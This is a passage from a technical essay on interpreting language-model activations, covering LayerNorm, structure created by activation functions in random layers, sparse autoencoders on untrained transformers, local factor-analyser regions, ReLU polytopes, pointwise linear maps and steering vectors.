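LayerNorm may also make networks easier to interpret. An MLP with ReLU units divides its input space into regions and applies a different linear map (plus a constant) in each. Without normalisation, making an activation longer can push it into another region, so a direction could have one effect when weak and a different one when strong. *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* points out that LayerNorm prevents this, because activations that point the same way become the same vector before they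 reach the MLP, whatever their length. The essay concludes that training models without LayerNorm might make them harder to understand.

"Monosemantic" here means only that an MLP applies the same map all the way along a direction, not that the direction corresponds to one concept, which is the usual meaning. The argument also applies only to the direction of the whole activation, while researchers usually care about a direction that is one part of a larger sum. Adding 4, 8 or 12 units along $B$ to 3 units along $A$ turns the whole vector by 53, 69 or 76 degrees, so the vector may cross several regions in which the MLP applies different maps. The essay's author agreed with a commenter who raised this point. In GPT-2, the regions also have no sharp boundaries, because its activation function is a smoothed version of ReLU.

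The same property also makes it harder to treat a projection as the strength of a concept. If $\phi$ is the concept's direction, the projection $\phi^\top h$ doubles when the whole activation doubles, but the next layer's input stays the same. That input depends only on the concept's strength relative to everything else in the activation. For the same reason, adding more of a steering vector has diminishing returns. Going from 4 to 12 units along $B$ raises the reading along $B$ only from 0.8 to 0.97, but cuts the reading along $A$ from 0.6 to 0.24.

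An activation's length still affects later computation, because the residual stream carries it around each normalisation layer. If an MLP adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 10, it turns the stream by 27 degrees. The same output turns a stream of length 100 by only 3 degrees. A long activation is therefore harder for later layers to redirect, and an analyst who scales every activation to length one loses this information.

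## Components produced by activation functions, even without training

Each MLP in a transformer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies an activation function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The activation function distorts the data whatever the weights are, so even an untrained layer can produce structured outputs from unstructured inputs. This makes an untrained network a useful null model. If PCA or an SAE finds a kind of component in an untrained network, finding the same kind in a trained one isn't evidence of learning.

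### A layer with random weights

In *Representation anisotropy from nonlinear functions* (January 2026), Liu tested a very simple case with no training. Liu drew 10,000 inputs from a 100-dimensional Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, multiplied them by a random matrix to get 400 pre-activations per input, and applied an activation function. Liu then used a singular value decomposition to rank directions by how large the outputs were along them. This gives the same directions as PCA if the data are centred first, but Liu doesn't mention centring. Without it, the decomposition ranks directions by mean square instead of variance.

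With no activation function, no singular value stood out. With ReLU, the first singular value was far larger than the rest, and its direction had the same value for every neuron. SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, gave a similar result, but tanh, which squashes positive and negative values symmetrically, did not.

Liu also tried leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a slope $p$ instead of setting them to zero. For slopes above about 0.8, the first two singular values were nearly equal. Below that threshold, the first singular value grew rapidly as the slope decreased. Liu had expected a smooth change and couldn't explain the threshold.

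### Constant, linear and higher-order parts

Most of this follows from a short calculation. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation $z$ is standard normal. ReLU can be written as

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \frac{z}{2} + \frac{|z|}{2}$$

The two terms are uncorrelated, because $z|z|$ averages to zero, and each has a mean square of 1/4. But $|z|/2$ is never negative. Its average is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.40, and this constant accounts for $1/(2\pi)$ of its mean square. The neuron's total mean square of 1/2 therefore splits into

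$$\frac{1}{2} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{2\pi}}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{4}}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{2\pi}}_{\text{higher-order}}$$

or about 0.159, 0.250 and 0.091. Centring removes the constant part. The higher-order part then makes up 0.091 of a variance of 0.341, or 27%.

The same calculation works for other activation functions (GELU is another smooth relative of ReLU, used in GPT-2):

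| Activation function | Constant | Linear | Higher-order | Higher-order after centring | First singular value in Liu's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | Close to the second |
| ReLU | 32% | 50% | 18% | 27% | Far larger |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.8 | 0.8% | 98.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% | At the threshold |
| SiLU | 12% | 70% | 18% | 20% | Far larger |
| GELU | 19% | 59% | 22% | 28% | Not tested |
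| Tanh | 0% | 93% | 7% | 7% | Close to the second |

The figures for SiLU, GELU and tanh change with the scale of the pre-activations. Those for ReLU and leaky ReLU don't.

The constant part, at 32%, lies entirely along one direction. All 400 neurons have the same average, so their averages form a vector with equal entries and a squared length of $400/(2\pi)$, or about 64. The linear part is larger in total, but it is spread over 100 directions, with mean squares of roughly 0.25 to 2.25. The first singular value should therefore be about five times the second. An analyst who skipped centring might well interpret the first direction as a concept present in every input, when it is only the average output of a ReLU.

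This probably explains the threshold for leaky ReLU too. With slope $p$, the constant vector has a squared length of $400(1-p)^2/(2\pi)$, and the largest linear direction has a mean square of about $9(1+p)^2/4$. The two are equal at a slope of about 0.7, a little below the 0.8 that Liu observed. At higher slopes, the two leading directions both belong to the linear part and are almost the same size, so their ratio stays near 1. At lower slopes, the constant vector is the largest component, and the ratio grows as the slope falls.

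Liu tends to think the large first singular value is a bug that might make training inefficient. This value doesn't have to limit what the network can compute, because the MLP's second matrix maps the constant vector to a fixed vector, which a bias can cancel. An SAE's bias can also absorb such an offset, though often slowly.

### One input, two components

Centring does not remove the higher-order part, which appears as extra dimensions in PCA. For example, two neurons that receive a single input $z$ with weights 1 and −1 have pre-activations $z$ and $-z$, which lie on a straight line. After ReLU, one neuron is zero whenever the other is active, so the outputs lie along the two sides of a right angle.

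PCA on the centred outputs finds the difference between the two neurons, which equals $z$, and their sum, which equals $|z|$. These components account for 73% and 27% of the variance, respectively. Plotted against each other, they form a curve like the earlier parabola, but with a sharp corner instead of a smooth bend. Without centring, both components have the same mean square, so PCA can't determine them.

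In Liu's layer, the pre-activations fill only 100 of the 400 dimensions, because they are linear functions of 100 inputs. After ReLU, the outputs vary in all 400. The linear part of the outputs stays in the original 100 dimensions, but the higher-order part is spread thinly over all 400, so about 20% of the centred variance lies in the 300 new ones. An analyst who counted components would find up to 400 factors, although only 100 inputs generated the data.

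The extra dimensions, like the parabola's bend, are real and can be useful to later layers, but they don't correspond to additional variables in the input.

ReLU can also change which points are close together. In *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow*, Hehl, von Renesse and Weber (2025) prove that a sufficiently wide random linear layer is very likely to preserve each point's nearest neighbours, provided they are clearly closer than the other points. They also prove that, for any three points, some distance-preserving linear map followed by ReLU changes the order of the distances between them. So a cluster in a layer's outputs need not have been a cluster in its inputs. However, the second result is only that such a map exists. For inputs of equal length, a very wide random ReLU layer keeps the order of distances, because the similarity between two outputs increases with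 the similarity between the inputs.

### Variance in trained MLPs

Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, measured the variance before and after the activation function in models that they trained from scratch, mostly in the style of GPT-2 and Llama. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along component $j$. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and equals the number of dimensions if every direction has the same variance. In a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters, trained on Python code, the activation function raised this ratio throughout training. The leading components also held a smaller share of the variance afterwards. Both GELU and ReLU had these effects, although ReLU's ratio settled earlier and GELU's ended up higher.

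Jha and Reagen subtract the mean, which explains why their result seems to contradict Liu's finding that ReLU makes one direction dominate. In Liu's random layer, the pre-activations have a participation ratio of about 80. After ReLU, the ratio is about 127 if the mean is subtracted and about 9 if it isn't, so the same outputs can look more evenly spread than the pre-activations or far less.

Jha and Reagen describe the activation function as reawakening inactive directions, and suggest that this helps to disentangle features. But the participation ratio also rises in the random layer, whose inputs have no features to disentangle, so a rise doesn't by itself show disentangling. The outputs are a fixed function of the pre-activations, so they can't contain information that the pre-activations lack. A higher ratio may make information easier for the next layer to read, but it doesn't show that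 the network represents more variables.

Their correlations with performance have a similar weakness. Across eight MLP widths, models with a higher participation ratio made better predictions. But wider MLPs have more dimensions for the variance to occupy, and they usually predict better anyway.

Some measured effects are much too large for a random layer. When Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2 without normalisation layers, ReLU and leaky ReLU raised the participation ratio 20 to 300 times in the first two MLPs. In Liu's layer, the rise is only 1.6 times. If the pre-activations are Gaussian with mean zero, ReLU can't raise the centred ratio even fivefold, whatever their correlations. The trained models' pre-activations must therefore have had nonzero means or a non-Gaussian distribution, such as one with heavy tails. With GELU, the variance in the early layers barely changed and stayed concentrated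 in a few directions. The GELU model also had a higher prediction error, with a perplexity of 3.22 compared with 2.99 for ReLU.

How much the activation function spreads out the variance also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. In a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters, training with the common optimiser AdamW concentrated the pre-activations of early layers in a few directions, and the activation function then spread them out greatly. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the pre-activations were already well spread, and the activation function changed them little. So we can predict from a random layer that the centred variance will spread out, but not by how much.

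### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the control to whole networks. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

- The ordinary trained model.
- The model at step 0, with the random weights it had before training.
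- A re-randomised model, in which Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaced each trained weight matrix.
- A re-randomised model that kept the trained token embeddings and output matrix.
- A control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector at every position instead of the token's embedding, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

The SAEs used TopK with 32 active latents and had 64 latents for every dimension of the stream. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each latent from texts that activated it. Given only this description, the model then judged whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activated the latent. On the resulting score, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

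The trained and random models had similar scores, while the control scored near chance. The paper lists 16 example latents from the trained version of the largest model, with scores from 0.63 to 0.99 and an average of 0.85. The control's examples score close to 0.5. The random models were also broadly closer to the trained model than to the control on reconstruction error and other standard measures. Repeating part of the experiment with ten times as much SAE training data gave qualitatively similar results.

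The description score also depended little on the SAE's quality. On Pythia-1B, the researchers trained much smaller SAEs, with two latents per dimension and only four active at a time. These were clearly worse at reconstruction, but their latents scored about as well as those of the larger SAEs.

### Why random networks have readable latents

A random transformer still receives real text. At the start of the network, each activation is one of roughly 50,000 fixed vectors, one per token in the vocabulary. A dictionary with one latent per token could reconstruct these activations perfectly with a single active latent, even if the vectors were random. Later layers add their outputs to the residual stream without removing the embedding, so an SAE can find latents for individual tokens at any depth. The control removes this fixed mapping from tokens to vectors.

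Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for why activations in random networks look sparse. The input may already be a sparse sum of directions, which random layers preserve, or the random layers may themselves make data look sparser. They tested both with synthetic data, in which each point combined about five of 512 directions in a 256-dimensional space. SAEs could represent these points much more sparsely than Gaussian data with the same mean and variance, but the gap was much smaller after both datasets had passed through a random two-layer MLP with ReLU. They suggest that a random MLP's outputs can be represented fairly sparsely whatever the input. Word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

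These SAEs had no decoder bias, so their latents also had to reproduce any constant offset in the MLP's outputs, which may have affected the comparison. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

### What differed after training

Despite the similar scores, the latents respond to different things. In the 20th layer of a re-randomised Pythia-6.9B, one latent fired on the token "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. These texts have only the token in common, but the latent's written description refers to people or entities that have authority over something. Someone who read only the description might have thought the latent represented ownership.

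Heap and colleagues took many latents and calculated the entropy of each one's activity over different tokens. The entropy is low if a latent fires on one token and high if it fires on many. It was low at every depth in the random models but rose in the later layers of the trained models.

In the random models, latents that fired on many tokens usually scored poorly, but some in the trained model still had accurate descriptions. One in the 20th layer responded to film stars' surnames, including Dunham and Jolie. Its activity was spread over tokens about as widely as that of the control's latents, but its description scored 0.90. A random network is unlikely to group these names, because nothing in its weights connects them.

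Learning may even lower a network's average score, because latents for single tokens are the easiest to describe. The trained Pythia-6.9B scored worse in its later layers, where its latents were less tied to single tokens.

### Reading the control

The paper's first version, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The more careful revised version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, says the result doesn't imply that SAEs on trained models fail to find learned features, and directs its criticism at average description scores. agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* lists the result among the reasons people came to doubt SAEs, but notes that not all of the paper's findings are negative.

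A readable latent may reflect only the text and the architecture, so its readability doesn't seem to show that training produced it. But two sets of latents can have the same average score and very different contents, so similar scores from an untrained model don't prove that a trained model's latents are meaningless. Even a latent for a single token describes something real, since a language model needs information about which token it is processing.

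A better check for an individual latent is whether its behaviour depends on context. An untrained network could produce a latent that fires on "Stark" in every text, but for a latent to fire on the surname and not the town, the network must distinguish the two uses. This isn't proof of learning, because a random attention layer also mixes in neighbouring tokens, but a distinction produced that way should be haphazard and disappear with different random weights.

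*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reverses the experiment by keeping the network trained and making part of the SAE random. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points did nearly as well as an ordinary one. Its descriptions were 87% accurate, compared with 90% for the ordinary SAE, and it scored 0.73 rather than 0.72 on a test of editing facts. The paper presents this result as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs.

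The directions that stayed "close" to their starting points could still learn a lot, because they only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with those points. That allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with an entirely different, learned direction, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the decoder was completely fixed, the SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. However, the accuracy of a classifier that used only one latent hardly changed, because with more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

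## Decomposing only where the data or the network are nearly linear

In the two-neuron ReLU example, the outputs lie along the two sides of a right angle, so PCA on all of them gives two components. An analyst can fix this by keeping only the inputs with positive $z$, for which PCA gives one component with all the variance.

This works because, on that side of the corner, the outputs lie on a straight line and the network computes a single linear function. People use "linear region" for both, but the first is a property of the data and the second is a property of the network. The data are nearly linear where the activations in some part of activation space lie close to a flat subspace. The network is linear where it applies the same matrix (plus a constant) to every input in some part of its input space. Activations that form a circle can all fall within one region where the network is linear,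 and activations along a straight line can pass through many such regions.

### A circle and its arcs

Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius one. The variance is 1/2 in every direction, so PCA gives two equal components whose orientation is arbitrary. Now keep only an arc that extends by an angle $a$ to either side of its midpoint. The variances along the tangent at the midpoint and along the radius are

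$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin 2a}{4a} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sin 2a}{4a} - \left(\frac{\sin a}{a}\right)^2$$

| Arc kept | Variance along tangent | Variance along radius | PC1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50%, direction undetermined |
| 180° | 0.500 | 0.095 | 84% |
| 90° | 0.182 | 0.008 | 96% |
| 30° | 0.0225 | 0.0001 | 99.5% |

On a short arc, PC1 is the tangent and the second component explains almost no variance. The tangent depends on where the arc is, so arcs centred a quarter-turn apart have perpendicular first components. Arcs on opposite sides of the circle have the same PC1, but the points are in reverse order along it. For example, if the circle represented the days of the year, moving along PC1 towards later dates in March would mean moving towards earlier dates in September.

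An arc can also be too short. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, the variance along a 30° arc is about twice the noise variance, but the variance along a 10° arc is only a quarter of the noise variance. In a small sample, PC1 of the shorter arc could easily be noise.

### Dividing up activation space

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied this idea to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with a mixture of factor analysers. The mixture describes the activations as many overlapping Gaussian clouds, each with its own centre and its own few directions. An activation from region $k$ is

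$$h = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, $z$ holds their weights, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that is independent in each dimension. If $\pi_k$ is the share of activations in region $k$ and $\Psi$ the covariance of the noise, the probability that an activation belongs to region $k$ is

$$R_k(h) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k,\, W_k W_k^\top + \Psi)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_j,\, W_j W_j^\top + \Psi)}$$

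Training adjusts all of these quantities together to maximise the probability of the observed activations. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ within their subspace doesn't change the probabilities, so the data determine only the subspace, as with the two components of the full circle.

The researchers trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, on 100 million activations. Some regions were narrow, such as one for uses of the word "National", whose local directions separated sports leagues from committees and historic registers. Others were broad, such as one for genres of fiction, with one direction for fantasy and another for television comedy. Gemma's regions mostly corresponded to particular tokens, and Llama's mostly to themes.

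A single region often covers only part of a concept. Shafran and colleagues compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, and 61% had at least one neighbour with the same theme. Emotions, for example, were spread over several regions. SAE latents tile a curve in a similar way, except that each region has several directions of its own.

The regions aren't very flat, either. Replacing each activation with the nearest centre from a separate clustering gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the mixture's squared error, so the ten local directions removed only about a quarter to a third of the error left by centres alone. The largest mixtures had lower error than published SAEs in two of the four layers tested and higher error in the other two, although the paper's text reports lower error for the SAEs throughout.

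Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of each reconstruction people could interpret, weighting every part by its length. They found 96% for the mixtures and 29% for the SAEs, but the gap is hard to interpret because they tested the two methods differently. An SAE latent counted as interpretable if its existing description fitted the text, while a local offset counted if the activation's nearest neighbours within the region shared a concept that the farthest points lacked.

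### Finding and changing variables

A fairer comparison comes from a benchmark that tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a given variable, so that changing this part changes the model's answer as expected. Three tasks concern a city's continent, language and country. The fourth concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Two of the methods in the comparison are supervised: masking uses labelled examples to select dimensions, and alignment search uses them to learn a subspace. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

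| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Masking | Alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
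| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAEs on every task and beat PCA on all but one. Like the SAEs, it needed labels to learn a mask that selected the useful components. The researchers fitted the mixtures to the benchmark's own training examples and reported the best of several settings, advantages that the SAEs probably lacked.

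To test whether locality was responsible, they replaced the mixture with a single factor analyser for all activations, with as many directions as one region of the mixture. The single analyser did as well as the mixture on the city tasks, but on answer position it reached only 35% in both models, compared with 80.2% and 70.5% for the mixtures.

Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that harder tasks require local structure, but the single analyser may have had too few directions. The mixtures for this task had 100 or 250 regions, so they had at least 100 times as many directions as the single analyser. PCA, which also uses one set of directions for all activations, reached 77.9% and 74.3%.

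In another test on Gemma, the mask could select centres but not local directions. Accuracy hardly changed on the city tasks, but on answer position it fell from 80% to 39%. So either an activation's region or a set of global directions is enough to find a city's continent. The benchmark can't show which description is closer to what the network uses.

For steering, the researchers moved activations part of the way towards a region's centre:

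$$h \;\to\; (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

A language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. The median score for steering with the centres was about twice that of SAE latents in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although Llama's layer 8 was an exception. Prompting the model worked better than steering with either the centres or SAE latents. The comparison used only the centres, so it supports steering towards a place in activation space but doesn't test the local directions.

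### Polytopes in ReLU networks

Linear regions in the second sense have been studied for longer. ReLU units divide the input space into regions according to which neurons are on, and each region has its own linear map. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs with the same on-off pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides.

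Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed using these regions, called polytopes, to interpret networks in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, because a direction's effect can change from one polytope to another. For example, when they lengthened an image classifier's activations for a cougar without changing their direction, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah.

The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so few are likely to contain enough activations for PCA. But crossing one boundary switches only one neuron on or off, and adjacent polytopes usually have similar maps. Black and colleagues therefore clustered activations by their on-off patterns, and most clusters had a single recognisable meaning. They did the same for GPT-2 Small, although its activation function is smooth and so doesn't create exact polytopes.

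They also tested whether boundaries separate activations with different meanings. In the trained image classifier, activations for images of different classes had slightly more boundaries per unit of distance between them than activations for images of the same class. This difference grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network.

Two other results were less favourable. Global directions from non-negative matrix factorisation, a relative of PCA, also had mostly consistent meanings in GPT-2 Small, even though they crossed many regions. When the researchers lengthened activations, the classifier often changed its answer where there were few boundaries between regions. So dense boundaries marked, at best, how far an activation could shrink before its direction changed meaning. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the approach was worth giving up directions that are valid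 everywhere.

### A linear map for a single input

Today's language models use smooth activation functions, attention and normalisation, so they don't have flat-sided regions. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, obtained an exact linear map anyway, for one input at a time. The method writes each operation as $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input. It then freezes every $A(x)$ at the value it had during an ordinary run:

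- In a normalisation layer, it freezes the scale, as in direct logit attribution.
- In an attention layer, it freezes how much each position attends to the others.
- In an activation function such as $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, it freezes the sigmoid.

With no bias terms, the whole network becomes a sum of one matrix per input token:

$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^*$$

Here $x_i^*$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $y^*$ is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. In Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, this sum matched the real output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$.

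This map's components come from a singular value decomposition of each matrix, so they describe the calculation rather than the spread of any data. Given the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The leading output directions corresponded to tokens such as "most" and "first", and the leading input directions to "bridge" and "Marin". In Qwen 3 14B, which predicted "only", words about bridges and highways appeared around layer 25, and "only" became prominent in later layers.

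The matrices were also close to rank one. Golden measured this by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the square of the largest one. Across 100 short phrases, this ratio averaged 1.06 for the first token in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, and it was higher at later tokens in Qwen. An untrained network would be a useful comparison, because multiplying many random matrices can also leave one dominant singular value.

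An exact match at one input is a weak test of such a map, because many matrices send a given $x^*$ to a given $y^*$, including some unrelated to the network. Golden's map is more informative because it uses the network's own weights, but it doesn't show how the output changes when the input does. For the activation function $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$ at $x = -2$, the output is −0.238 and the frozen slope is 0.119. If $x$ rises to −1.9, the frozen map predicts a rise in output to −0.226, but the output actually falls to −0.247.

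In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on or off, so the same map holds throughout a polytope. The sigmoid, the attention weights and the scale all change whenever $x$ changes, so a map that depends on them is exact only at a single point. The paper's first version was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), but the published version calls them "pointwise linear". Golden adds that the map changes greatly even a short distance away, although real inputs consist of whole tokens and never take most of the values in between.

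Even so, part of a map can carry over to other inputs. Golden computed a map at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to "Here is a painting of the" and mixed the result into the activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued the second prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge. There are only three published examples, one per model.

### How far a direction remains valid

Steering assumes that adding a vector has a similar effect on many inputs. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) gives some support for this by comparing the ordinary derivatives of single layers on different inputs. The subspaces in which a layer responds most strongly had a similarity across inputs of about 0.8 in early and late layers, and less in middle layers. This doesn't contradict Golden, whose maps cover many layers at once and aren't ordinary derivatives.

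The size of the change also matters. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proves that the error of a linear prediction is at most proportional to the square of the intervention's size, with a constant that depends on how strongly the network curves. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) finds the same scaling for steering before an MLP, including its normalisation layer.

In the earlier attribution patching example, the linear estimate for adding 4 units along $B$ was off by 0.40. It would be off by 0.17 for 2 units and by 0.05 for 1 unit. A steering vector has to be large enough to change the model's behaviour, and the linear prediction may be poor at that size.

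Braun found that steering moved the model away from the target behaviour on about a third of the questions across the 36 sets, though the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the set. Each steering vector was the average of many differences between activations with and without the behaviour. In the sets easiest to steer, these differences were typically about twice as long as their average. In the hardest sets, they were more than four times as long, because they pointed in such different directions that they largely cancelled out when averaged.

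If all the differences have the same length, a ratio of two means their average cosine with the steering vector is 0.5, and a ratio of four means it is 0.25. So even in the most favourable sets, a typical difference was about 60 degrees from the vector meant to represent it.

This fits Braun's explanation that the representations aren't linear. But the differences could also vary in direction because the activations contain a lot of unrelated variation, or because the model barely represents the behaviour. Fitting a separate vector in each region of activation space would help distinguish these explanations, since it should improve steering mainly if the representation is curved.

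Trying other linear directions doesn't settle the question. Linear discriminant analysis completely separated the two kinds of activation, even in a set that was hard to steer, but it was fitted and tested on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 dimensions. When there are more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can separate the points under almost any labelling.

A steering vector that works need not be the direction the network itself uses, either. Braun trained vectors with seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but worked about equally well on average. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. If $J$ is the derivative of the model's output at an activation and $Jv_0 = 0$, then for small changes the vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. An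 exact $v_0$ may not exist in the middle layers, because the output has many more dimensions than the activation, but in practice it is enough if many directions have almost no effect. Since $J$ depends on the input, two vectors that are interchangeable on one prompt may have different effects on another.

### The cost of leaving things out

Restricting an analysis to a region can create components as well as remove them. Suppose two independent quantities are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. They are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so PCA has no preferred direction. If an analyst keeps only the points where their sum is positive, the correlation becomes −0.5 and PC1 accounts for 75% of the variance. PC1 runs parallel to the boundary, and its direction comes entirely from the choice of that boundary.

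The mixtures have no such sharp cuts, but researchers still have to choose the number of regions. Increasing that number made more of Gemma's regions narrow and changed what the local directions described, but didn't consistently improve steering. The mixture also assigns an unfamiliar activation to an existing region even if none fits, and the activation's local coordinates then mean very little.

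Local components are also harder to compare across regions. Each region's directions can rotate freely within their subspace, so the third direction in one region need not correspond to the third in another. An analyst can use a global direction to compare a concept's strength in two texts. Doing this with local directions requires a rule for matching them between regions, and when the regions lie around a circle, even a careful rule can reverse "earlier" and "later".

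None of these studies measured how many global components disappear when an analyst restricts the data. Shafran and colleagues came closest with their single factor analyser, but they compared accuracies and didn't match the components. Black and colleagues compared global directions with clusters of on-off patterns, not with directions fitted inside each cluster. Golden's maps have no global counterpart. A direct test would fit the same method to all the activations and then within regions, keeping the total number of directions the same, and check which components survive on new data.

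The network may also rely on the excluded part. Leaving out extreme tokens makes the other activations easier to decompose, but Qwen stops working without the component those tokens create. In the two-neuron example, each side of the corner is linear, but a later layer that uses $|z|$ depends on the switch between them. Similarly, with attention frozen, Golden's singular vectors can show what the model took from the token "bridge", but not why it attended to that token.
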